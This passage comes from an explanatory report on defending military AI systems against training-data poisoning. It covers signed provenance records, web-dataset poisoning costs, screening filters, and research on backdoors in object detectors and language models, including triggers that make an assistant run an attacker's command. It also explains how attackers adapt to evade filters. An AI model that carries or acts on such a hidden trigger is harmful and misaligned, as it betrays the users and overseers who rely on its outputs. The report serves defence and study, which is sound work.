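$$h_{12}=H(h_1\,\|\,h_2),\qquad h_{34}=H(h_3\,\|\,h_4),\qquad r=H(h_{12}\,\|\,h_{34}),$$

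where $\|$ means placing one hash after the other. The last hash, $r$, is the root. Changing, adding or removing any file changes the root, so one signature on the root covers the whole set.

The tree also allows a short proof that an image belongs to the set. Someone who has $x_3$ and the signed root needs only $h_4$ and $h_{12}$. They hash $x_3$, combine the result with $h_4$ to get $h_{34}$, combine that with $h_{12}$, and compare the answer with the root. The proof needs one extra hash per level of the tree, and each level has half as many hashes as the one below. For a million images, the number of levels is

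$$\lceil\log_2 1{,}000{,}000\rceil=20,\quad\text{because}\quad 2^{19}=524{,}288<1{,}000{,}000<2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576.$$

Twenty hashes take up 640 bytes, while a list of all million hashes would take up 32 megabytes. An archive of 5 million frames, about the size of Ukraine's, would need only 23 hashes per proof. But a proof for one image doesn't show what else the developers used. To confirm that a training run used the approved set and nothing more, the computer has to hash every file and rebuild the root.

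### The drone detector's record

The most detailed official advice on such records is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI and the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. It recommends recording data changes in a signed ledger that can be added to but not edited. Whoever supplies the original data should sign it, and whoever later changes it should sign the new version. For the reconnaissance drone, this advice might produce the following record.

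| Step | What the record contains | What the software hashes | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Time, position, camera, drone and mission | Each short segment of video, together with the previous segment's hash | The drone, with its own key |
| Transfer | Sender, receiver, arrival time, missing segments | Segments as they arrive | The receiving station |
| Labelling | Boxes, classes, labelling rules, any model that proposed boxes | Each image together with its label | The annotator, then a reviewer |
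| Cleaning | Every crop, conversion and deletion, with the reason | Each new version, linked to the old one | The engineer who made the change |
| Splitting | Which flights went into the training and test sets | A hash tree for each set | The data manager |
| Training | Code, base model, settings, roots of both sets | All the files again, then the finished model | The engineer in charge of the run |

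Recording is the hardest step to protect because the drone carries the signing key. An enemy who recovers the drone might extract the key and sign false footage with it. If each drone has its own key, the army can revoke one without distrusting the whole fleet. The army also needs to know which footage the drone signed before the enemy took it. A trusted time-stamp can show this, since a separate service signs the footage's hash together with the time. But a drone with a jammed link can't reach the service, so the receiving station would have to request the time-stamp when the footage arrives. The army might then have to reject genuine footage that arrived after the drone was lost.

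Many files may fail the hash check during transfer without any attack, because radio links lose data and software often recompresses video on the way. If operators see hundreds of harmless failures a day, they will probably start accepting failed files without investigating. The drone should therefore hash the compressed version that it sends.

At the labelling step, the hash has to cover the image and its label together. Otherwise, an intruder could relabel every rocket launcher as a lorry and all the images would still pass the hash check.

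Cleaning changes many of the files, and every crop or resize produces a new hash. The agencies advise storing each permanent change as a new entry. Recording deletions matters as much, since an attacker could weaken the detector by removing all the frames of one vehicle in snow. The agencies accept that an army may need to delete old material, but the ledger can still keep the deleted file's hash and the reason for its removal.

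The record also helps engineers separate training data from test data. The agencies want the two sets not to overlap, but comparing hashes finds only exact duplicates. Two consecutive video frames have different hashes even if they look identical to a person. If the record shows which flight each frame came from, engineers can put all the frames from a flight in the same set.

Before each training run, the software should check the database's certificate. If the check fails, the agencies recommend aborting the run and auditing the whole database. An army under pressure to update its drones that week may be reluctant to do this, so commanders should decide in advance who can overrule a failed check. Signing the finished model and listing its components in an AI bill of materials are part of the release process.

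Each ledger entry can contain the hash of the entry before it, so anyone who rewrites an old entry must also rewrite all the later ones. An organisation that holds every copy and every key could still rewrite the whole chain. To guard against this, the army could regularly send the latest hash to an outside body, such as an auditor or an ally, which would notice if the history no longer matched that hash.

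The 2025 advice isn't binding. In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency only "encouraged" defence companies and owners of national security systems to review the advice. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had already included documenting the life cycle of data and models in its *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), but the 2025 advice is more specific about signatures and ledgers.

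### PROV, content credentials and data statements

Armies, contractors and allies can exchange provenance records more easily if they describe events in the same way. *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), divides provenance into entities, activities and agents. For the drone, a video clip, a labelled frame and a trained detector are entities. A labelling session is an activity that uses the clip and generates the labelled frame. The annotator is an agent, and a record can show that she acted on behalf of a contractor, which acted for the army. Under the standard, an agent that delegates work keeps some responsibility for the outcome.

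PROV also separates using a file from deriving something from it. A program training a detector might open a million frames and discard 50,000 as too blurred. It used all of them, but the detector derives from only 950,000. If the record lists only the frames used, investigators who later find a poisoned frame won't know whether it affected the model.

PROV is a format for recording claims, not for testing them. *The PROV Data Model*, from the documentation for prov, a software library that implements the standard, explains that a PROV record captures someone's account and that two conflicting accounts can both be valid PROV. An army would still need hashes and signatures to show who made each claim and whether anyone had changed it since.

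Content Credentials store the description and the signature together in the media file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) developed them as an open standard for images, video, audio and documents. A camera or editing program writes a manifest describing the file's origin and edits, adds a hash of the content and signs the manifest. Another program can then check that the content still matches the hash and that the signer is on a trusted list. C2PA (2025) also maintains a list of trusted time-stamp services, so a checker can tell whether a signature was made before the certificate expired.

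C2PA credentials could suit commercial images that pass through several companies before they reach an army. But anyone can strip the credentials from a file, and many genuine photographs never had any, so their absence proves little. The coalition recommends adding an invisible watermark that software can use to find a stored copy of the manifest. C2PA plans to support, but does not yet support, the quantum-resistant signatures that the agencies recommend in case future computers can forge the types common today. An army could follow the agencies' advice by adding its own quantum-resistant signature to each file when it arrives.

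Unlike these records, a data statement helps developers judge whether a dataset suits their purpose. It describes in ordinary language what the dataset contains, how people collected it and what biases it may have. For the drone, it might state that 80% of the frames come from summer and that no frame shows a certain howitzer from above. The agencies count missing or altered metadata as a security risk, and advise checking that it is complete and consistent before training. The data statement therefore needs a signature too, since an attacker who changed "mostly summer" to "all seasons" could persuade an army to use the detector in winter.

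### Datasets that change after curation

Many large public image datasets are lists of web links with captions, because storage costs, privacy or copyright prevent the maintainers from distributing the images. Each developer downloads the images separately, sometimes years later. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that the images may have changed by then. When a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and put different images at the old addresses. They called this split-view poisoning, because the maintainers and the developer see different data.

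"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" examined ten datasets and found that all of them linked to lapsed domains that were for sale. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have been enough to control at least 0.01% of each dataset. For LAION-400M, a set of about 408 million images, that is roughly 40,000 images. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and by the day of its release in August 2022, $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of its images.

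To see whether people still downloaded the datasets, the researchers bought some of the domains and logged the requests, returning an error instead of an image. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They then trained a model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, but kept the captions, which an attacker could not have changed. The model gave a chosen picture the wrong label in 60% of the trials. Controlling the images with suitable captions needed for this attack would have cost up to $1,000.

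Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already tried this. They searched two of the datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different images, and found nothing malicious. That makes a past attack on those two datasets less likely, but they inspected only a sample of the many altered images in the larger one.

Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way because developers train on periodic snapshots of the site. Volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but a bad edit made just before a snapshot stays in it permanently. The researchers estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, but acknowledged that bans and limits on editing would reduce the share. They suggested holding each snapshot back for a day or so and applying any corrections that trusted moderators made in that time.

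Hashes can stop split-view poisoning. The curator publishes the hash of each image beside its link, and the developer's software discards any download that doesn't match. But websites often resize or re-encode images for harmless reasons. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who required exact matches would lose about 60% of the surviving images. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match one.

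An army can avoid most of this loss by downloading a dataset once and keeping its own signed copy. But a signature made on arrival also covers any image that someone replaced before the download, and only a hash recorded when the dataset was curated can reveal the replacement.

### Web data since the 2023 study

After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the ten datasets began to include image hashes, and the researchers added an optional hash check to the most popular download tool. But three large datasets released after the first version of their paper had no hashes. In their 2025 guidance, the cyber agencies repeat the study's cost estimates and ask curators to publish hashes, periodically download their own data again, and review any changes.

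Hash lists can also help to remove material from a dataset after its release. LAION (2024), the organisation behind several of the datasets, reissued its set of five billion links after Stanford researchers found that some led to suspected child abuse images. It used lists of link and image hashes to find and remove those links. Reissuing the set did not remove them from copies that developers had already downloaded, or correct the models they had already trained.

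General web crawls have no trusted original to hash, so a correct hash would show only that the crawler had copied a page faithfully, even if the page was propaganda. Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages, supplies much of the text that language models learn from. According to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), Common Crawl had archived about 40,000 English-language items from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network by November 2025. That is a tiny share of the archive, and developers filter the pages before training, so these items may never have reached a model.

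An attacker can also poison training data without owning a website. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that public comment sections are a workable route into training data, while advertisements probably aren't. It estimates a 0.15% probability of inclusion across Common Crawl, enough to affect more documents than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3, a recent training collection. Some people already publish tools that feed poisoned text to web crawlers. In 11 of the online threads collected by *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), people claimed that this text gets past developers' filters, and in 16 they expected the filters to remove it.

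For crawled data, the agencies mainly suggest relying on consensus, for example trusting an image and its caption only if they appear together on many websites. This works better for common subjects than for military ones. A new Russian vehicle may appear in just one video, which 50 sites have copied, and those copies would look like consensus. If an organisation can't check crawled data properly, the agencies advise it not to use the data until better safeguards exist.

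That advice comes too late for the commercial language models on GenAI.mil, which were trained on public web data long before the Department of Defense adopted them. The department can ask suppliers for assurances about their data, as the agencies recommend, but it has no practical way to inspect the data.

### Sources with gaps in their history

An army can use commercial and open-source imagery of places that its drones can't reach. A satellite company can certify how it processed its images, but for a photograph from social media the army can usually record only the web address, the account, the time of download and the file's hash. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, cites an example from the Modern War Institute at West Point in which an enemy changes how its vehicles look in images that will train a target-recognition system. Developers could limit the damage by giving untraceable images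 less weight in training and keeping them out of the test set.

Contracted labellers can put valid signatures on false labels. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) warns that standard procedures don't cover insiders, or developers who modify a dataset under a false name that appears trustworthy. Assigning frames to annotators at random helps expose false labels. If a contractor employs 50 annotators, two of whom take bribes, and software sends each frame to two annotators at random, there are $50\times49/2=1{,}225$ possible pairs, so only one frame in 1,225, on average, will go to both bribed annotators. Otherwise, a false label from either of them will nearly always conflict with an honest one. This check requires the contractor to give each annotator a separate key, because a shared company signature would hide who made which label.

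An army that trains on allied data must partly trust the ally's account of where the data came from. Ukraine anonymises its footage before sharing it, which changes every file, so the files no longer match the hashes of the originals. Ukraine could sign the anonymised files and include the original hashes, but a British company could not check the connection without seeing the originals. The company also cannot download the raw data, but it could ask for the signed root of the hash tree for the dataset it trained on. If Ukraine later found poisoned frames, short hash-tree proofs would show whether they were in that dataset.

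Classified sources create a conflict between secrecy and traceability. A complete list of sensors, places and times would be very useful to an enemy, so the provenance record may need as much protection as the footage. One solution is to replace a source's name with a hash and let a cleared auditor check it against the real name. A plain hash would be too weak, because an enemy who stole the record could hash every possible source name, perhaps only 200 of them, and see which one matched. Adding a long random number to the name before hashing prevents this, as long as the agency that owns the source keeps the number secret. Developers without clearance could then see that 3,000 frames came from the same source and remove them together, without learning what the source was.

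Synthetic data, such as computer-generated pictures of rare vehicles, can have an unusually complete record. Developers can save the generator's version, its settings and the random number that started each run, and may be able to reproduce the image to check it. But if the generator is itself a trained model, its history matters too. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* makes this point about models that learn from other models' answers, because poison can pass between them even if every file has a valid signature. The record should include the data used to train the generator, which a commercial supplier may refuse to disclose.

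Nobody can recreate the missing provenance records of an old archive. An army can hash and sign a folder of 2009 drone video today, but the signature protects only against later changes. Archivists may be able to infer a date from the file format or a location from the landscape, but they should mark such details as inferences so that later readers don't mistake them for original entries. Statistical tests for poisoned data are more important for these files because there is little else to check.

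### Authentic files with false content

Video of a plywood decoy rocket launcher can pass every check in the drone detector's provenance record. The drone signs the video, an annotator signs the label "rocket launcher" in good faith, and the detector trains on a mislabeled decoy. If the enemy has also deceived the drone's satellite navigation, the record will contain a signed but false position. A valid signature shows only that a file hasn't changed since someone with the right key signed it, not that the scene was real or the label correct.

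C2PA says that its credentials cannot establish whether content is true. They can also be wrong about where content came from. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the photographer Adam Horshack got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. The cryptography worked, but the camera's sensor had never captured the image. A military drone that signs whatever its software supplies could have the same flaw, so a red team should test the camera as well as the database.

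Nikon paused the service and said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. But heise online's *Photo news* reported that some verification websites still accepted the false images. Revocation works only if the recipient checks for it, so a field unit without a network connection might accept a captured drone's footage for days after headquarters had cancelled the key.

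Even when a provenance record fails to prevent a false label, it can make the damage much easier to repair. Suppose investigators discover that an annotator who labelled 12,000 of the detector's million frames took bribes. With signed labels, engineers can find all 12,000, identify every model trained on them and have other people check the frames. At 30 seconds a frame, the check takes 100 hours. Without the record, they would have to check all million frames, which would take more than 8,000 hours, or keep using a detector that they know someone has tampered with.

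## Detecting poisoned training data

When provenance records are missing, or the enemy staged the scenes or supplied the images, developers can still examine the data itself. Screening software scores each image or document by how suspicious it looks, and people inspect or delete those with the highest scores.

### What screening software looks for

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
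| Label check | Images and their labels | Images whose labels a model disputes |
| Activation clustering | Images, labels and a model trained on them | Each class split into two groups, one of which may be poisoned |
| Spectral signatures | Images, labels and a model trained on them | A score for each image |
| Autoencoder reconstruction | Images, plus a small set known to be clean | A score for each image, based on its oddest area |
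| Influence estimate | Training data, the trained model and a mistake it made | Training images ranked by how much they contributed to the mistake |

Software might check labels by dividing the dataset into five parts, training a model on four and using it to label the fifth, then repeating this until every image has a second label. If an annotator labelled a vehicle as a lorry and the model is 98% confident that it is a rocket launcher, a person should look at the image. The check fails if the same false label occurs throughout the data, because the model will learn it too. It also misses clean-label poisoning, in which the labels are correct.

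Checking a random sample by hand can be enough to detect poisoning if much of the data is poisoned. If 20% of the labels are false, someone who checks 30 images has a 99.9% chance of seeing at least one false label. If only 0.1% are false, they would need to check about 3,000 images for a 95% chance.

Activation clustering looks for poisoned images by comparing their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes an image. Suppose an attacker has put a trigger on pictures of rocket launchers and labelled them as lorries. The model learns to recognise ordinary lorries by their cabs and cargo beds, but it classifies the poisoned images by the trigger, so their activations differ. The software collects the activations for every image labelled "lorry" and splits them into two groups. A small, compact group may be the poisoned images, but it may also be clean images that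 differ from the rest, such as lorries in snow.

Spectral signatures use the same activations but score each image separately. Let $r_i$ be the activations for image $i$, $\bar r$ the average for its class, and $v$ the direction in which the activations of that class vary most. The score is

$$s_i=\big((r_i-\bar r)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

If a share $\epsilon$ of the class contains a trigger that shifts the activations by a distance $\Delta$, the trigger adds $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)\Delta^2$ to the variance in that direction. The poisoned images get high scores if this makes the trigger's direction the one with the most variance. Suppose the variance would otherwise be 1 in the trigger's direction and 4 in the direction that separates summer from winter. The trigger's direction then has the most variance only if $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)\Delta^2>3$. With 10% of the class poisoned, $\Delta$ must be above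 5.8. With 1%, it must be above 17, so a backdoor that needs few images is harder to find.

Researchers developed both methods for models that give each image one label. Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022) point out in *BadDet* that most backdoor defences for such models don't carry over to object detectors. They adapted one that checks incoming images, and it missed at least 30% of the poisoned images when set to reject 5% of the clean ones. Engineers could collect activations for each labelled box instead of each image, but this would miss any vehicle whose box an attacker had deleted from the labels to teach the detector to ignore it.

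An influence estimate starts from a known mistake. For each training example $z$, it estimates how the loss on the mistaken image, $z_{\text{err}}$, would change if $z$ had counted slightly more in training:

$$I(z)=-\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{err}})^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta L(z)$ measures how the loss on $z$ changes with the model's parameters. $H$ measures the curvature of the total training loss, which determines how easily one example can move the parameters. A large positive influence score means that $z$ made the mistake worse. After the collision in Plymouth, engineers could have started from the frame with the multicoloured flag and looked for training images that contributed to the error. For a model with a million parameters, $H$ has a trillion entries, so software has to approximate it. Engineers also can't use the method until somebody has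 seen the backdoor work.

### Poisoning a military vehicle detector

Chan and colleagues described four backdoor attacks on object detectors, in which a small chessboard pattern could create a phantom object, change the class of a nearby object, change the class of every object in the image, or make an object vanish. They poisoned between 10% and 30% of the training images. On public photo collections, phantom objects appeared at more than 95% of the triggers, and people vanished in 55–80% of cases.

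After the poisoned detectors were fine-tuned on clean images, the phantom attack still worked more than 90% of the time and the vanishing attack more than half the time, while the success rates of the two attacks that changed an object's class fell below 20%. This fits NIST's account of hidden behaviours that survive when developers fine-tune a base model on clean data.

In *AutoDetect* (2025), Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tested one of these attacks on images of military vehicles. Few military datasets are public, so they built their own, MilCivVeh, from online pictures. It has 1,456 images with 2,438 labelled objects in three classes: civilian cars, military trucks and military tanks. They chose the attack that changes the class of every object in the image, here to "military truck". They added a patch to the top-left corner of some training images,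 changed the labels and fine-tuned two detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv10. They tried nine patch sizes, from 10 to 50 pixels across.

They measured performance on clean images with the F1 score, which combines the share of objects found with the share of detections that are correct. A perfect score is 100%.

| Detector | Share of images poisoned | Attack success | F1 score on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
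| YOLOv3 | None | – | 94% |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 17–29% | 77–86% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 35–52% | 62–75% |
| YOLOv10 | None | – | 95% |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 5–10% | 88–92% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 17–39% | 80–86% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 37–50% | 65–77% |

The attack needed a large amount of poisoned data to work even half the time, and with that much the detector performed so badly on clean images that its developers would have noticed. The detectors often misclassified vehicles as trucks when the image contained no patch, in many cases at least as often as when it did. Liezenga and colleagues therefore suspect that the false labels caused most of the damage and that the detectors had hardly learned the trigger. They conclude that poisoning attacks on object detectors are still underdeveloped, but warn that clean-label attacks, which already work on image classifiers with much less poisoned data, would be more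 dangerous if someone adapted them to object detectors.

Newer attacks are stronger. *BadDet+* (2026) reports that its triggers made detectors miss objects in about 97–98% of cases on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. For two of the three detectors tested, average precision on clean images fell by only about one percentage point. *DETOUR* (2026) compares backdoor attacks on practical features, such as whether the trigger works at any position and from several fields of view, both of which a vehicle crew would need. Neither result proves that the attacks would work on tanks filmed from a drone, but an army shouldn't assume that such attacks require poisoning 40% of the training data.

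Even the 2022 attacks could use fewer poisoned images if the target was rare. Chan and colleagues tried to hide sheep, which appear much less often than people in their dataset. With 1% of the images poisoned, the detector missed 37% of the sheep. An attacker might likewise need to alter few images to hide a rarely photographed howitzer.

### How AutoDetect finds patches

Liezenga and colleagues' screening method, AutoDetect, looks for patches in the training images without using the detector. It uses an autoencoder, a model that compresses an image into fewer numbers and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs rebuilds ordinary scenes fairly well but makes larger errors on an unfamiliar printed pattern.

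The software scales each image to 320 by 320 pixels, rebuilds it and measures the error at every pixel. It slides a 25-by-25-pixel window across the image and records the average error at each position. The image's score is the highest of these averages, because averaging over the whole image would hide a small patch. The developers fit a normal distribution to the window errors from a small clean set (99 images for MilCivVeh), and the software flags any image whose score lies above a chosen percentile of that distribution. Liezenga and colleagues suggest the 95th or higher. The percentile applies to windows rather than images, so setting it at the 95th doesn't mean that the software will flag 5% of clean images. An army would have to measure the share of clean images flagged on its own data.

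For the test, Liezenga and colleagues made a poisoned copy of every image by blending in a colourful 25-pixel-wide patch at a random position. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen poisoned image higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | COCO | MilCivVeh | VOC2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | 0.965 | 0.941 | 0.970 |
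| TRACE | 0.924 | – | 0.939 |
| PAD | 0.633 | 0.902 | 0.725 |
| PaDiM | 0.637 | 0.538 | 0.555 |

VOC2007 is another collection of everyday photographs. TRACE looks for poisoned images by how consistently a detector responds to them, and its figures come from its own developers. PAD, the patch filter that took about 30 seconds per image in the laboratory tests, was so slow here that Liezenga and colleagues ran it on only part of the two larger datasets. PaDiM comes from factory inspection, where it looks for product defects. Three other factory inspection methods scored about 0.5 on COCO, probably because pictures of the same product are nearly identical, while street scenes vary too much for these methods to establish a normal pattern.

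AutoDetect's result on MilCivVeh is encouraging because its autoencoder was trained only on COCO. An army might therefore need just a small clean sample of its own images, which people could check by hand. But the score depends heavily on patch size. On COCO, AUROC fell to 0.80 for a patch 20 pixels across, 0.53 for 15 pixels and 0.50 for 10. Smaller windows helped with the 15-pixel patch but only slightly with the 10-pixel one. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such small patches matter, but the 10-pixel patch gave their most successful attack on YOLOv10 when 30% of the data was poisoned. False labels may explain some of that success.

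The evidence has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. MilCivVeh is small, and most of its pictures show vehicles from ground level. The patches were digital, so AutoDetect's performance on printed ones is unknown. The researchers tested it against only one attack and don't expect it to detect poisoning that uses no patch. They also didn't remove the flagged images and retrain a detector, which would have shown whether the screening prevents the harm.

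### Why most alarms can be false

In the AutoDetect test, half of the images were poisoned. A real dataset would probably contain far less poison, so most alarms could be false, as with the filter for injected instructions. Let $\pi$ be the share of images that are poisoned, $d$ the share of those that the filter catches, and $f$ its false-positive rate, the share of clean images that it wrongly flags. The share of flagged images that are really poisoned is

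$$\frac{d\pi}{d\pi+f(1-\pi)}.$$

Take a dataset of 100,000 images and a filter that catches 90% of the poison with a 5% false-positive rate.

| Share poisoned | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged | Total flagged | Poisoned share of flagged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 47,500 | 95% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 | 1.8% |

The filter is equally good in every row, but at 0.1% a reviewer would go through about 56 flagged images for each poisoned one.

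*Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports a detection model that correctly classified more than 99% of traffic-sign images as clean or poisoned. Half of those images were poisoned, and the model had trained on examples of the same attack. If it misclassified 0.9% of clean images and 0.9% of poisoned ones, and only 0.1% of a dataset was poisoned, about 90% of the images it flagged would be clean.

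Deleting every image the filter flags would, in the 1% case, remove about 5% of the clean images and still leave 100 poisoned ones. A filter that flags unusual pictures will tend to remove a larger share of the clean images showing burnt-out tanks, odd camouflage and new enemy vehicles, which are the images an army most needs to keep.

People could review the flagged images instead. At 30 seconds each, 5,850 images would take about 49 hours, which is feasible, but a reviewer can recognise a strange patch or a false label and probably not a clean-label perturbation. Running another filter first would reduce the work. If two filters had these error rates and made their errors independently, both would flag about 810 of the 1,000 poisoned images and 248 of the 99,000 clean ones, so 77% of the images flagged by both would be poisoned. But two filters that both detect odd textures will make many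 of the same errors.

Grouping alarms by source can also help separate real alarms from false ones. If 200 images came from one website, a 5% false-positive rate would produce about ten alarms. Sixty alarms would be a good reason to investigate the website, even if no single image was convincing evidence of poisoning.

### How 250 documents planted a backdoor

Language models learn from far more text than anyone can read, so it matters how much poisoned text an attacker needs. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025).

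The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model received about 20 tokens, or fragments of text, per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text at random positions. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, for 72 models in total.

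The poisoned documents were meant to teach the model a harmless hidden behaviour, writing gibberish after a trigger word. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. To test a model, the researchers gave it the beginnings of 300 texts, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity, or unpredictability, of its continuations. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

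With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size, while the attack failed at every size with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The pattern was similar in fine-tuning. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples made GPT-3.5 Turbo switch from English to German more than 80% of the time when the input contained a trigger, whether the whole set had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

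The study's largest model had 13 billion parameters, so the results don't support ExecutiveGov's claim to its defence readers that 250 poisoned documents would work on a language model "of any size". In its own account of the work, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code or ignoring safety rules. Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could implant, and it is easy to notice. The experiment also didn't include a quality filter, and an ordinary one might well have removed the poisoned documents.

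The study also didn't show that the gibberish backdoor survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In separate experiments with the language-switching backdoor, Souly and colleagues trained poisoned models to answer German questions in English. This nearly eliminated the backdoor in one model and cut its success rate to below 30% in another. However, the researchers trained directly against the hidden behaviour, and a real defender wouldn't know what that behaviour was.

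### What later experiments changed

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a backdoor for a more dangerous behaviour, downloading and running an attacker's program. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then used only clean data to turn them into assistants that issue computer commands.

The backdoor survived the clean training. When 0.1% of the text was poisoned and the trigger was an ordinary-looking folder name, the largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of the test prompts. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, it did so on about 10%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on general tests.

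The results give little support to a fixed threshold of 250 documents for every behaviour. Hu and colleagues reduced the amount of poison for the rare-string trigger, with one training run at each level. The success rate fell from 20% of prompts at the 0.1% level (roughly 500,000 documents) to 1.4% with 2,500 documents. The number of documents seems to matter much more for this behaviour than for gibberish. A 1.4% success rate could still help an attacker who gets many attempts.

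The poison Hu and colleagues used is also harder to filter because it contains no gibberish. Documents that stated the hidden rule in ordinary prose, such as in a technical note, worked better than imitation conversations in which an assistant followed it. The researchers argue that a filter would have to catch nearly all such documents, and they recommend controlling the sources of the data and checking an assistant's commands before they run.

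Current text filters are poor at detecting poisoned data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language model acting as a judge on 100 poisoned and 5,040 harmless examples from a mathematics dataset. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, and the best had an F1 score of 38%.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data rather than dilute it. In one experiment, they trained a small image classifier on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the false label 7, along with correctly labelled examples of other digits. The patch made the model mistake a 5, 6, 8 or 9 for a 7 only 9.8% of the time. When they added 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4, the rate rose to 60.5%.

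Their explanation is that the poisoned digits alone gave the model two possible reasons for the label 7, the shape of the digit and the patch. The clean digits ruled out the shape, so the model learned to rely on the patch. They found similar effects in language models. Developers should therefore test a suspicious batch of data in the mixture they intend to use, because a batch that passes when a model is trained on it alone could still create a backdoor when mixed with clean data.

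### Attackers who know the filter

An attacker who knows that an army uses AutoDetect can choose a smaller patch or one with less contrast. Liezenga and colleagues found that a picture of a banana was harder to detect than a chessboard. They blended their patches into the images at 80% strength, but Chan and colleagues found that almost invisible triggers, at 10% strength, still worked for three of their four attacks. An attacker could also use a natural trigger, such as a tarpaulin of a certain colour, which an autoencoder would rebuild as easily as any other tarpaulin.

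Other filters have similar weaknesses. An attacker can try to evade activation clustering and spectral signatures by making poisoned images that produce activations similar to those of clean ones, using a stand-in model to test them. If a filter catches 90% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through can publish 2,500. This costs more and increases the risk of discovery, but a state can easily afford 2,500 web pages.

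The attacker must usually act first, which gives the defender an advantage. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because developers can inspect the dataset and the trained model after the attacker has chosen the poison. The attacker can test the poison against every published filter, but not against one that the army has kept secret or one not yet invented. An army that keeps its training data can scan it again whenever a better method appears, remove any poison it finds, and retrain.

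This advantage is weaker when the army retrains a drone's vehicle detector every few weeks. The enemy can watch how the drones behave and change its poison between rounds of training. A backdoor found a year later may already have hidden vehicles in battle. The army should therefore test its filters against adaptive attacks before relying on them. A red team that knows how the filters work could plant poison in a copy of the dataset, at realistic rates such as 0.1%, and measure how much gets through. The developers should then train a detector on the filtered data, because even if a filter removes 90% of the poison, the remaining 10% may be enough to hide a tank.

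## Searching finished models for backdoors

A defence ministry that buys a finished vehicle detector cannot use dataset filters if the supplier keeps the training images because they are secret or valuable. The ministry receives only the model's weights and a report of high accuracy. High accuracy does not rule out a backdoor, so the ministry needs another way to decide whether to trust the detector.

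The ministry can still examine the file by running the detector on any image, calculating gradients and reading the activations. Then it must accept the model, reject it or try to repair it. Missing a backdoor could leave enemy vehicles undetected. Rejecting a clean model could waste a year, and repairing one may lower its accuracy for no benefit.

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, worked on this problem for several years in its TrojAI programme. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes the methods the programme's teams tried and how well they worked. The report uses "Trojan" to mean a backdoor.

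### Reconstructing a possible trigger

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, searches for the smallest change that makes a model give the same answer to every image. For each class $t$, the software looks for a mask $m$, which marks the pixels to change, and a pattern $p$ to put there:

$$\min_{m,p}\;\sum_x L\big(f_\theta((1-m)\odot x+m\odot p),\,t\big)+\lambda\|m\|_1.$$

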